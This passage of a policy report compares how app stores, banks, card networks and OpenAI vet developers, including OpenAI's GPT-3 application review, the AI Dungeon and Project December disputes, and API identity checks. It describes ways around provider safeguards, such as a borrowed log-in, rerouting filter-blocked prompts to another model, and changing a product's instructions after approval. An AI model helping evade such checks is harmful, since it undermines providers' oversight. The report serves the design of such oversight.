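Losing an account is much more serious, and few developers get one back. About 5% of those whose accounts Apple terminated in 2025 appealed, and about 5% of those appeals succeeded. For removed apps, the success rate was 1.6%. Apple says most appeals fail because most of these cases involve fraud. This is plausible, but Apple is judging its own decisions, and the figures would include any honest developers it mistook for fraudsters. Developers in the EU have a separate complaints procedure, which they hardly use. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*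 lists 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, which took about four days each to process on average.

Apple's rules kept some legitimate products out of its store. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google each tried to offer iPhone apps for streaming games, and Apple rejected all three. It then changed its guidelines to allow such services only if every game had its own app and its own review. None of the three companies accepted this, and Nvidia and Microsoft reached iPhone users through the web instead.

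Apple also faced complaints of inconsistency. According to Epic's filings, Apple removed an app in 2013 because two senior executives insisted on it, although Shoemaker objected that the guidelines gave no clear reason to do so. Shoemaker also testified that Apple had rejected Google's telephone app, Google Voice, on a pretext because it feared the competition. The judge found little objective evidence that Apple systematically favoured its own products, and noted that Shoemaker had admitted Apple didn't know how to respond to Google Voice because it was so new. Novel products are likely to have this trouble with any reviewer, since the written rules describe products that already exist.

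Google requires some developers to test an app before release, and lists this among the measures that have kept bad actors out. An honest developer working alone needs time and other people's help to do this testing. Google has published how many bad apps it blocked, but not how many good ones its requirements delayed or discouraged.

Central control over an app store also gives governments a way to get apps removed. In 2025 Apple removed 2,045 apps from individual countries' stores in response to government demands, 1,213 of them in Russia.

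### Identity checks beyond Google's store

In 2025 Google's scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. In response, Google is extending the identity verification it already requires in its own store to developers who distribute Android apps elsewhere. After a trial with early participants, it announced in February 2026 that it would open verification to all developers that year. Google argues that having a real, accountable identity behind every app will stop bad actors from using anonymity to cause harm repeatedly.

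Kotzias and colleagues found some support for this. One company in their data used many developer accounts for its apps, so that if Google removed some, the others could stay in the store. About 1.8 million of the 12 million devices had apps signed with test keys that come with Android's public source code. Anyone can use those keys, so the signature doesn't identify who made the app. Google Play doesn't accept such apps, but people could get them elsewhere.

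However, an identity check doesn't examine the software. Necro, the most widespread malware in the same study, reached about 680,000 devices, and one of the apps that carried it was CamScanner, a popular document scanner. CamScanner's developers blamed an advertising component from another company. The developers were already identifiable, so verifying their identity would not have kept the malware out.

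The burden falls mostly on people who don't use Google's store, some of them deliberately. A volunteer who gives away an open-source app on a website may have no dealings with Google, and may have good reasons to stay anonymous, for instance if the app helps people avoid censorship. As a concession, Google offers students and hobbyists a special account that lets them skip full verification if they distribute to a limited number of devices. That is enough for a class project, but a volunteer whose free app has thousands of users must either identify themselves to Google or keep within the device limit.

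### A fixed program and a changeable one

App stores review a specific file that the developer signs and submits, and each new version needs a new submission. But an approved app can still change by taking new instructions from its developer's server. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025, about a third of all its removals, for passing review as something like a puzzle or a calculator and then changing to commit fraud. Respectable companies can also change an app after approval. Epic's dispute with Apple began when Epic broke Apple's rules by using what it called a "hotfix" to let *Fortnite* players on iPhones pay Epic directly, as Courthouse News reported.

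For a product built on a model API, this gap covers almost everything the product does. The developer of a homework tutor, for example, sends the model written instructions along with each pupil's question, and can rewrite those instructions at any time. A few new sentences could turn the tutor into a romantic companion. The file on the phone and the API key would stay the same, and the developer would have nothing to resubmit. The answers also depend on what each user types, so a reviewer who tries the product for 12 minutes sees only a small sample of what it can do, and a second reviewer who typed something else might reach a different verdict.

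Apple sees little of how people use an app, because the app runs on their phones. The provider has an advantage here, because its model runs on computers that it or its cloud partner controls, and every request includes the developer's instructions. The provider could therefore compare those instructions with the purpose the developer declared at sign-up, and ask for a new review when the two no longer match.

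## Payment processors and banks: customer checks and their measured results

Card networks already require a bank that handles a shop's card payments to repeat its entry checks if the shop changes owner, moves to another country or changes what it does, whether the shop declares the change or the bank notices it. Researchers have also tested financial checks by approaching banks and company-formation agents thousands of times to see what they would ask for. Those tests are better evidence than anything Facebook or the app stores have published about themselves.

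### What a bank has to find out

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments, sets international standards against money laundering. Member countries write the standards into law, and banks that ignore them risk large fines. According to *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), a bank opening an account for a company must see the company's by-laws, its registered address and proof that it exists. Most importantly, the bank needs either a verified copy of a passport or similar document for the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls the company, or a visit from that person.

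Banks try to identify a company's beneficial owner because the company may be a shell, which has no real business but can still hold accounts and property. Anyone can set one up online within days for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Its listed director may be a nominee, a professional stand-in who fills that role for hundreds of companies without knowing who owns them. A bank that checks only the nominee's passport doesn't find out who owns the company.

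The bank must also rate the customer's risk. Under FATF's risk-based approach, riskier customers, such as those from countries with a lot of corruption or terrorist financing, should get more scrutiny. Findley and colleagues give the example of someone who walks into a branch with a suitcase of cash. That isn't illegal, but the bank should ask for stronger proof of identity and evidence of where the money came from, and report the visit to the authorities.

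Once a customer has an account, the bank monitors the account's transactions and files a suspicious-activity report if something looks wrong. Many countries forbid the bank to tell the customer about the report because that would warn a criminal, but the secrecy also prevents an honest customer from correcting a mistake.

Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by the UK regulator, which found that over half of British banks had failed to apply the extra checks to high-risk customers, with some explaining that the customers were "very nice".

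### How card networks delegate vetting

Card networks such as Mastercard license banks, known as acquirers, to sign up merchants and process their card sales. Many small merchants instead join through a payment facilitator, a company that signs up merchants under its own contract with an acquirer. The facilitator vets the merchants, and the network holds the acquirer responsible for both the facilitator and its merchants.

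Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires the acquirer to verify information about the business and its main owners, check them against sanctions lists and confirm that the business is legal where it operates. The acquirer must keep records of these checks for at least two years after the contract ends. The records may include bank statements, suppliers' invoices and photographs from a visit to the premises.

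After sign-up, the acquirer compares each merchant's daily sales with its average over at least 90 days. For a new merchant, the acquirer instead uses the turnover forecast in the merchant's business plan. Trained staff must analyse fraud alerts within 24 hours. Shah and colleagues want AI providers to monitor their customers in much the same way.

Mastercard requires separate registration, at $500 a year for each merchant, for riskier lines of business, including online gambling, pharmacies, adult content and cryptocurrency. A US gambling site must have an independent certificate showing that it checks its customers' age and location. An adult site that lets people upload videos must verify each uploader's identity with a government document, review the videos before publishing them and resolve complaints within seven business days. Mastercard's rules apply to both the site and the uploader,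 though it has a contract with neither, because each company in the chain has to impose the rules on the next. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, let developers decide whether to identify their end users.

### Who pays for a fraudulent merchant

Suppose a website sells phones that it never sends. The buyers complain to the banks that issued their cards, which refund them and reclaim the money from the acquirer, a reversal called a chargeback. The acquirer then tries to recover the money from the merchant, or from the facilitator that brought the merchant in. If the merchant has disappeared, one of the companies that approved it bears the loss, so these companies have a direct financial reason to vet merchants carefully.

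Mastercard can also fine an acquirer for poor screening. If the acquirer doesn't fix the problems within 30 days, the fine is up to $100,000 for each further 30 days, capped at $500,000 a year. These sums are small for a large bank, so chargebacks are probably the stronger incentive.

Mastercard identifies merchants with too many chargebacks by dividing each month's chargebacks by the merchant's transactions in the month before. This can make an honest seasonal business look bad. For example, a toy shop might have 10,000 card sales in December and 1,000 in January. If 20 of the December customers dispute their purchases in February, the shop's chargeback rate for February is 2%, although only 0.2% of its December sales were disputed.

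AI providers would find the chargeback system hard to copy. A chargeback works because there is a payment of a known amount to reverse. Someone harmed by a product built on a model API may never have paid anyone, and the harm may have no obvious monetary value, so the loss doesn't automatically fall on the provider that approved the developer.

### The shared list of terminated merchants

If an acquirer drops a merchant for fraud or certain other reasons, it must add the merchant to a Mastercard database called MATCH Pro. Acquirers must search the database before they accept a new merchant, and each missed search can cost them up to $5,000. A fraudster who loses one account therefore can't simply open another at a different bank under the same name. A ban by one AI provider doesn't affect a developer's access to other providers unless the providers share information.

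The disadvantage is that one acquirer's mistake affects the merchant's applications to all the others. According to Tagada, a payments company, a listing can keep a business from getting a new merchant account for up to five years, and only the acquirer that made the listing can request early removal. Merchants can't search the database. According to Designerly's *How to Get off the MATCH List (And Avoid Being Blacklisted Again)*, they usually learn of a listing when another acquirer rejects them.

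Some of the listed merchants are victims. Paystand's *High-Risk Merchant Lists and MATCH* includes identity theft among the reasons for a listing, where someone used a merchant's or owner's identity to open an account. The entry warns other acquirers about the thief but names the victim. MidMetrics' *13 Reasons You Might Get Put on the MATCH List* reports that the charity Habitat for Humanity was once listed because criminals obtained its merchant account number and used it to process card payments. (A developer whose API key is stolen could be blamed in the same way.) Seamless Chex's *How Does the MATCH List Work?* says that merchants that suffered data breaches can also be listed. These companies write for worried merchants and may overstate how often victims are listed, but the rules clearly allow it.

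### Asking for an untraceable company

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman report a test they ran in 2010 and 2011 on agents who set up companies for clients. Under FATF's standards, the authorities must be able to find out who owns a company, which in practice depends on the agent having asked. The researchers posed as 21 fictional consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. The consultants said they wanted a company and preferred confidentiality, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents they would need.

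The researchers randomly varied the emails so that any difference in the replies would come from the wording. The low-risk consultant lived in a country such as Sweden or New Zealand. The corruption-risk consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the rules or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

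The agents asked for no identity documents in 22% of their replies. In another 26%, they asked for some identification but not the certified copy that the researchers understood the standard to require. They asked for the certified copy in about 25% and refused the business in the rest. One agent told a terrorism-risk customer that it could form the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

The table below shows the results for four of the versions in the international part of the study. The last column is the number of requests for certified identification divided by the number of replies.

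| Customer | Emails | No reply | Refused | No ID required | Certified ID required | Certified ID, share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 37% |
| Offered extra payment | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 28% |

The last column hardly changes across the three customers, whereas it would be much higher for the second and third than for the first if agents had followed the risk-based approach. Findley and colleagues stress that agents were less likely to demand certified documents from the corruption-risk customer. Most of that drop occurs because fewer agents replied to him, and those who did reply treated him much like the Swedish customer.

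A missing reply is hard to interpret, since an agent might be ignoring a suspicious customer or might never answer foreign emails. When the researchers later sent a harmless question to the firms that hadn't replied, the vast majority ignored that too. But the terrorism-risk emails got noticeably fewer replies than the low-risk ones, so some agents were evidently screening out risky customers by not answering.

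Reminding agents of the international rules made no significant difference. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, did reduce offers of anonymous companies. It also reduced requests for proper identification, so some agents seem to have avoided the customer altogether.

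### Rules on paper and rules in practice

Agents who set up companies checked customers' identities more reliably in tax havens than in rich OECD countries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a customer would have had to approach, on average, more than 25 agents in tax havens to get an untraceable company, but only about 10 in rich OECD countries. In the United States, which did not license these agents, 274 of the 660 replies required no identification. Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes a journalist who tried to get an untraceable company from one agent in Belize and one in Delaware in 2012. The Belize agent followed the identification rule, but the Delaware agent asked no questions. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues), which covered 1,639 firms, also found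 lower compliance in OECD countries.

Identity checks can work if someone supervises the people who carry them out. Agents in several countries that regulated them almost always asked for documents. Findley, Gullo and colleagues also found that agents tended to behave better in countries with stricter laws on paper. They call this correlation relatively strong, but with an *r*² of 0.17, differences in the law account for only about a sixth of the variation in behaviour.

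The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. Many governments had tightened their rules in the meantime, but the share of emails that led to an offer requiring no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second round used a different pool of agents, so the decline in compliance may not be real, but it would be hard to argue that it had improved.

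The public register of company owners was one of the main reforms of that decade. When Findley, Gullo and colleagues wrote in 2022, Britain's register did not require proof, and one entry listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025. A provider that asks developers to describe themselves without checking their answers will also collect false entries.

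### Asking banks for an account

Banks might be more careful, since they face heavier regulation and much larger fines. The researchers set up about a dozen companies and tried to open accounts for them at 5,000 banks, including the headquarters of the banks in the international wire-transfer network. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) lists the companies' locations. Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles as tax havens, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh as corruption risks, and Pakistan as a terrorism-financing risk. This time the companies legally existed (one in Pakistan was still being registered), one of the researchers owned them, and the emails contained no false information.

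The researchers sent 15,563 emails and received 3,532 replies, or 22.7%. In an earlier test with a harmless question, about 25% of banks replied, so most of the non-replies probably had nothing to do with risk.

Banks were more likely to refuse or not answer when the email contained one of the strongest warning signs, which were a company from Pakistan or an insistence on keeping the owner's identity secret. Their responses to the other versions differed little. Banks seemed to simply accept or reject customers rather than ask riskier ones for more proof. They also treated a company with $30 million in revenue much like one with $500,000, which is odd if they were knowingly taking risks for profit.

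In their 2021 draft, the researchers called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk", but the abstract in *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* describes them as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. The later wording fits the Pakistani result better. Both versions rely on what banks wrote in emails, so the experiment measures the first stage of the check better than the whole of it. A bank that sends everyone the same list of documents might still examine a risky customer more closely once the application arrives.

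About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that they had to be the owner's, so a passport from the assistant who wrote the email would apparently have been enough. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that large organisations fall into routines, and collecting a passport copy easily becomes one. Working out who controls a company takes judgement, because people can control one in many ways. FATF's president made a similar complaint in 2021, saying that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "basic tick-box approach", making sure that forms were complete without looking at the real risks.

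Examining only high-risk applicants eases the base-rate problem, because the screen then wrongly refuses far fewer people. Banks have official lists of risk factors to help them focus on these applicants, but the experiments suggest that they mostly don't. An AI provider that asks every developer for the same document would make the same mistake.

### How much criminal money the system stops

In the best-known estimate of the overall results, Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate: authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay about $8 billion a year in penalties.

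These numbers are rough. Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering* quotes an abstract in which Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings "cannot be definitive". But the conclusion doesn't depend on exact numbers. Even if the authorities intercepted ten times more than estimated, they would stop only 1% of the money, and compliance would cost ten times what they recovered.

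A more serious objection is that intercepted money is the wrong thing to count. A system that deterred every money launderer would intercept nothing and score zero. The measure also leaves out the help that bank records give police in tracing suspects and proving other crimes. *Uncomfortable truths?*, an earlier paper that also relied on the share of criminal funds seized, called that share an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. The 0.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to the catch rate of any particular check, such as the one a bank makes when it opens an account.

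Defenders of the system still need evidence that it deters people. The experiments make strong deterrence less plausible, at least for shell companies, because a criminal who can get an untraceable company by emailing about ten agents has little reason to give up. Official evaluations don't settle the question. Pol cites a 2018 study by Levi, Reuter and Halliday, which found that the international reviews of each country's controls were little like what social scientists would call an evaluation, a test of whether a policy achieves its goals.

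### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

Much of the $300 billion pays for checks on people who have done nothing wrong, and some of those people lose their accounts or never get one. Banks sometimes stop serving a whole category of customer, which is known as de-risking. The usual examples are charities that work in war zones and small firms that send migrants' wages home. Their business is legal, but it involves cash, poor paperwork or countries with a high risk rating.

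Banks have an incentive to refuse small charities. A small charity brings in little revenue, and investigating its partners abroad takes hours of staff time. If the bank accepts a charity that turns out to fund terrorists, it may face a very large fine, and the employees responsible may lose their jobs. One senior banker told Findley and colleagues that the standard response to such lapses was to "reach out and throttle an underling". A bank that wrongly refuses an honest charity usually loses only the charity's fees.

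The bank experiment contains a measured example of this, although the researchers designed it to study something else. Their Pakistani entities were lawful, and the owner was an academic with real research income, so banks that refused them because of the connection with Pakistan did so falsely. Under the risk-based approach, a bank would have examined the customer more closely and cleared them, but a bank that only accepts or rejects skips that step.

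Some people can't supply the documents that customer checks require. An agent in St Kitts, whose reply the researchers considered typical of good practice, asked for certified copies of a passport or driving licence and of two utility bills, as well as reference letters from a bank and a business associate. A refugee may have no valid passport. Someone who rents a room may have no bill in their own name, and a person opening a first account can't get a letter from a bank. AI companies that ask developers for identity documents will exclude some honest people for the same reasons, while a criminal with money can hire a nominee whose papers are in order.

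## OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications, 2020 to 2022

When OpenAI began selling access to its large language model GPT-3 in June 2020, it mostly asked customers what they wanted to build rather than who they were. GPT-3 continued whatever text a developer sent it, so the same interface could summarise customer complaints or produce spam. OpenAI had eventually let anyone download its previous model, GPT-2, but it kept GPT-3 on its own computers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: it needed revenue, few firms could run so large a model themselves, and it could cut off a harmful use, which is impossible once people have their own copies.

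Developers first had to request access to a private beta. Those who got in could experiment, but they needed a second approval before launching an application. Packt's *Going live*, a chapter for developers, explains that OpenAI counted an application as live once it served the model's output to more than five people, including colleagues. A developer who passed that limit without approval could lose the API key without warning, and possibly the account permanently.

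### What reviewers asked

OpenAI's reviewers asked whether the company currently supported the proposed use, how open-ended and risky it was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users were. Open-endedness mattered a great deal because an application that let people type any prompt and get pages of text back would have given the public the access to GPT-3 that OpenAI was restricting. Developers could improve their chances of approval by having a person check the output, filtering it, limiting its length or keeping the product to one topic.

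OpenAI asked for a LinkedIn profile, a company and a website on its Pre-Launch Review Request form, but applicants who had none of these could say so and continue. Most of the form was about the product. Developers described it in up to five lines, gave the maximum lengths of user input and model output, and listed their safeguards. They also sent a video of up to two minutes per feature, which had to show how the application handled at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI promised to respond, typically within two business days, with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. Apple reviewed apps somewhat faster, and Facebook in 2018 was far slower.

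OpenAI could continue reviewing a product after launch. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, is based partly on interviews with OpenAI staff. It describes employees getting test log-ins from a developer and trying to misuse the product. One employee said OpenAI could also check automatically that a product still put the same instructions at the start of every request.

### What OpenAI allowed

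According to *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), OpenAI judged every application case by case, but its guidelines gave developers an idea of their chances. The handbook's example, a program that answered questions only from a file its developer had supplied, fell under "Almost-always approvable". OpenAI "sometimes" approved tools that summarised text, if they used its content filter and took no more than 150 tokens (words or word fragments) of input, about a paragraph. In the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer got the impression that splitting a 600-token text into four requests might be acceptable, in which case the limit restricted very little.

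OpenAI refused political and adult applications, tools that posted to social media or news sites, targeted advertising, and products that dealt with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry or credit checks. It also refused open-ended chatbots because, according to a reply in *Is it allowed if I use the API*, users could become attached to the bot, misuse it, or steer it towards medical or legal advice. One version of the guidelines barred end users from writing their own prompts. In *Questions on Usage Guidelines*, a developer took this to mean that a user could enter the topic "artificial intelligence" but couldn't ask for a blog title about it.

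Honest developers complained mainly about uncertainty. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one wrote that OpenAI had changed the rules when their team was halfway through building a product, and no longer allowed it. Another participant argued that a character in a game could hardly mislead anyone about the real world, and suspected that OpenAI had banned "non-platonic" replies to avoid bad publicity. In jkane's forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, developers asked to see approved requests to help them judge the grey areas. An OpenAI employee replied that the company wanted to help people get approved and tried to give feedback when it refused a request.

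OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (March 2021) reported that more than 300 applications were using the model and that tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform. It did not give the number of refusals, so readers cannot work out how many legitimate products the review kept off the market.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game from Latitude, a start-up in Utah. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game is extremely open-ended, but OpenAI knew it well. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3, promoted the game in its marketing, and exempted Latitude from the profanity, hate speech and sexual content filters that most customers had to use.

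In April 2021, nine months after AI Dungeon adopted GPT-3, OpenAI told the game's developer, Latitude, that some players were using it to generate sexual scenes involving children. Wired reported that a new OpenAI monitoring system had revealed this. Latitude later wrote in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it had learned of such stories and approached OpenAI itself. In both accounts, someone found the problem by looking at what players were writing. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had been "ahead of the curve" in monitoring political content, but that this case was something of a surprise.

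OpenAI demanded immediate action. Latitude says it could either adopt OpenAI's filters, which would also block sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games, or write its own very quickly. Latitude wrote its own filters. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that the company began testing them on April 26 without telling players.

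Players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. Latitude's software banned some people by mistake, including some who hadn't written the offending text. Players then discovered unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model to the game. Latitude removed it and trained a new model. But the company says it later found that OpenAI's underlying model also contained such material, so the game could introduce a forbidden scene unprompted.

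Players also objected to strangers reading their stories, which Latitude says it had to allow to keep its access. Many used the game to write private erotica about adults, which Latitude permitted. One player exploited a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures and found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000.

Their worry about privacy soon proved justified. On May 27 Latitude learned that about 100 extracts from players' stories had appeared on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the extracts to a contractor labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor responsible.

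The two companies reached a compromise in August. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) quotes Latitude's announcement that when a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. Latitude kept its ban on sexual content involving children, but a scene that only OpenAI objected to could now continue on a different model. Latitude ended manual review of stories that month and later changed its main provider.

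### Project December

OpenAI had no chance to review Project December, Jason Rohrer's chatbot service, before it opened to the public in the summer of 2020. Rohrer, an independent game designer in California, opened it using a GPT-3 log-in he got from a Twitter follower who was in the beta, as Jason Fagone reported in *The Jessica Simulation* (2021), a feature for the San Francisco Chronicle. For $5, people could talk to ready-made characters such as Samantha, a friendly companion, or write a short description of someone for GPT-3 to play.

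Fagone's article was about Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian who used the service to simulate his fiancée eight years after her death. His first conversation with the simulation lasted ten hours. Barbeau said nothing else like it existed, apart from psychics and mediums who took advantage of people.

Project December ran for about a year without OpenAI's approval, although the guidelines ruled out the open-ended conversation it offered. Rohrer told CodeNewbie, a programming podcast, that this was possible only by "flying under OpenAI's radar". That ended in the summer of 2021, when he asked the company for more capacity. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), within days of the Chronicle article OpenAI raised concerns that people could train their bots to be racist or overtly sexual. Rohrer said OpenAI wanted him to record and monitor every conversation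 and flag the problematic ones.

Rohrer refused, calling a talk with a chatbot "the most private conversation you can have". OpenAI's insistence on recording such conversations created a real privacy risk, given that AI Dungeon players' stories had leaked only a few months earlier. OpenAI also worried that a bot might encourage a depressed person to commit suicide, or tell someone how to vote. Rohrer dismissed this as a "hyper-moral stance" and said the idea that his chatbots could be dangerous was laughable, though he had earlier told Fagone that a model like GPT-3 was "potentially dangerous".

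On September 1, 2021, Rohrer posted the email in which OpenAI ended his access. The service could still use weaker models, but he soon decided to shut Samantha down. Gadgets 360 (2021) quotes his claim ten days later that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any matching accounts. The Next Web (2021), however, defended OpenAI's right not to support what its writer called a "snake oil project".

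OpenAI's detailed product reviews did not stop Project December's developer, who was using a borrowed log-in. OpenAI could have caught the project earlier by checking who was using each account, or by noticing that one supposed beta tester was generating conversations for paying members of the public.

### The misuse OpenAI found

OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. If they were all developers, they made up very roughly 1% of the tens of thousands of developers on the platform, but some may have been end users of other people's products.

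OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading content under false identities, and for malware written with Codex, its code-writing model. It also encountered misuse that it either hadn't anticipated or hadn't expected to be so common, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

OpenAI also misjudged one of its main precautions. It limited how much text an application could generate at once because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. Developers therefore shortened their products' answers and justified the length on a form. When OpenAI tested longer outputs with a small number of customers, it found that the limits had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts which amplify misleading content might be the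 greater danger.

The post doesn't separate the misusers whom reviewers turned away from those whom OpenAI caught after launch. It also doesn't establish that influence operations were rare, because they would have been hard to detect. Shevlane describes how Liam Porr, a Berkeley student, spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 posting self-help articles written by GPT-3 as though a person had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr had no access of his own, so a doctoral student ran the prompts for him. OpenAI didn't intervene, and the posts ended when Porr decided to stop. As Porr pointed out, the text looked ordinary, and the deception lay in publishing it without a label, which OpenAI couldn't see.

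### How the review ended

OpenAI removed its controls over about a year. The dates after 2021 come from the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 18, 2021 | OpenAI drops the waitlist in supported countries but still reviews applications before launch |
| March 9, 2022 | It reorganises its guidelines around a process called App Review |
| June 7, 2022 | It sorts applications into categories, with requirements for each |
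| October 25, 2022 | Developers who follow the policies can launch as soon as they submit their application |
| November 9, 2022 | Developers no longer have to register applications at all, and OpenAI relies on automated and manual monitoring |

In the short period when developers could launch without waiting, they had to send OpenAI an identifier for each end user, according to OpenAI's registration form. OpenAI now only recommends this. Some of its other old conditions are also now recommendations, such as limiting the length of inputs and outputs.

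Three weeks after the last change, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of the kind it had refused to let other developers build. It resumed verifying API customers in 2025 and approving individual products in 2026, for certain sensitive capabilities.

### Why OpenAI gave it up

OpenAI attributed the end of the waitlist to improved safeguards. At the time, OpenAI (2021) cited models that followed instructions more reliably and a free content filter, and the following March it said it had become more confident that it could detect misuse. In its changelog, OpenAI gave no reason for the two changes that ended application review. The safeguards were also still crude. In March 2021 OpenAI had deliberately set its filter to block too much, and that November it banned adult content because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material.

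Volume explains part of the change. In March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000, so reading everything would have taken 37,500 people, and OpenAI had to automate its monitoring. Reviewing applications was a much smaller job. The 300 products that went live in nine months amount to fewer than two per working day, though refusals and resubmissions may have added to the work. The work presumably grew once anyone in a supported country could sign up, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of applications for 2022.

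The evidence that competition led to OpenAI's change is circumstantial. AI21, a rival provider, let customers launch compliant products "without any additional approval", according to its *Responsible use* page, but the page is undated and may be later than OpenAI's change. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* notes that Microsoft had launched its own service selling GPT-3 shortly before the waitlist ended. Developers also had alternatives by then. Rohrer had already connected Project December to GPT-J, an open-weight model, and Latitude later moved most of its business elsewhere. OpenAI said in March 2022 that it wanted to avoid "excessive friction" for developers, but it did not mention rivals in any of its statements.

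The documents best support the view that OpenAI deliberately moved from reviewing proposals to monitoring use. In an interview no later than 2021, an OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company wanted technology to do 95% of the work of preventing misuse. OpenAI's experience also favored monitoring, because the review form did not help in either of the year's two big disputes. Latitude could have described its game honestly without knowing what its players would type, and Rohrer had not filled in the form when he launched.

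## Identity checks for API customers, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI stopped approving individual GPT-3 products in November 2022, ending a review that had mostly concerned the products themselves. In April 2025 it started checking API customers again through a process called organization verification, in which it asked some of them for a passport or driving licence to identify the person behind the account.

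OpenAI presented the identity check as a way to "unlock access to the most advanced models and capabilities", as quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. Customers who declined kept access to the older models. A forum guide, *FAQ: Getting started with the OpenAI API*, later listed what they couldn't use, including summaries of a model's reasoning, the video model Sora 2, and streaming (displaying an answer as the model writes it) on GPT-5 and two other models.

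OpenAI said it introduced verification because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies, and that the checks would reduce unsafe use while still giving other developers more advanced models. It did not answer a question about which threats it had in mind, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. Three months earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft researchers saw people they believed were linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI may therefore have been worried about distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Withholding reasoning summaries would fit that explanation, but OpenAI didn't confirm it.

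### How the check works

An OpenAI organisation is an account that a company's developers share for API access. To verify the organisation, one of its owners follows a link from the settings page to Persona, an identity-verification firm, and photographs a physical ID. If asked, the owner also takes a selfie, which must match the photo on the ID. OpenAI's guide, *API Organization Verification*, rules out scans, screenshots and digital driving licences.

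OpenAI then makes its own decision. In the forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, an employee said that an organisation could fail even with a valid ID if it had tripped an "integrity flag", a term the employee didn't define. Some large customers could use o3 without verifying because OpenAI already trusted them, based on factors such as account age and billing record.

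By August 2026 OpenAI had added a business check, which replaces the ID check for some products and is used alongside it for others. The customer gives the company's legal name and address, a tax or registration number if requested, and information about the company's activities or how it intends to use OpenAI. OpenAI may compare these details with official registration or tax records, screen the company for risk, and ask for evidence that the person submitting the details is authorized to do so.

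OpenAI had considered verifying developers for some time. In an undated case study, Persona says that when OpenAI had about 100 million active users, it thought asking everyone for a government ID would be excessive and hired Persona to check new sign-ups against sanctions lists instead. Jake Brill, who led product work for OpenAI's integrity team, mentioned verifying developers and looking up their companies in business registries as a possible next step.

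### From one organisation every 90 days to one

The rules became stricter in several ways between 2025 and October 2026.

| | 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per person | One organisation every 90 days | One account or organisation |
| Business records | Not part of the standard check | Registration or tax check for some customers |
| Manual exceptions | In rare cases | None |
| Trying again after a refusal | No self-service retry | Only where the particular process allows it |

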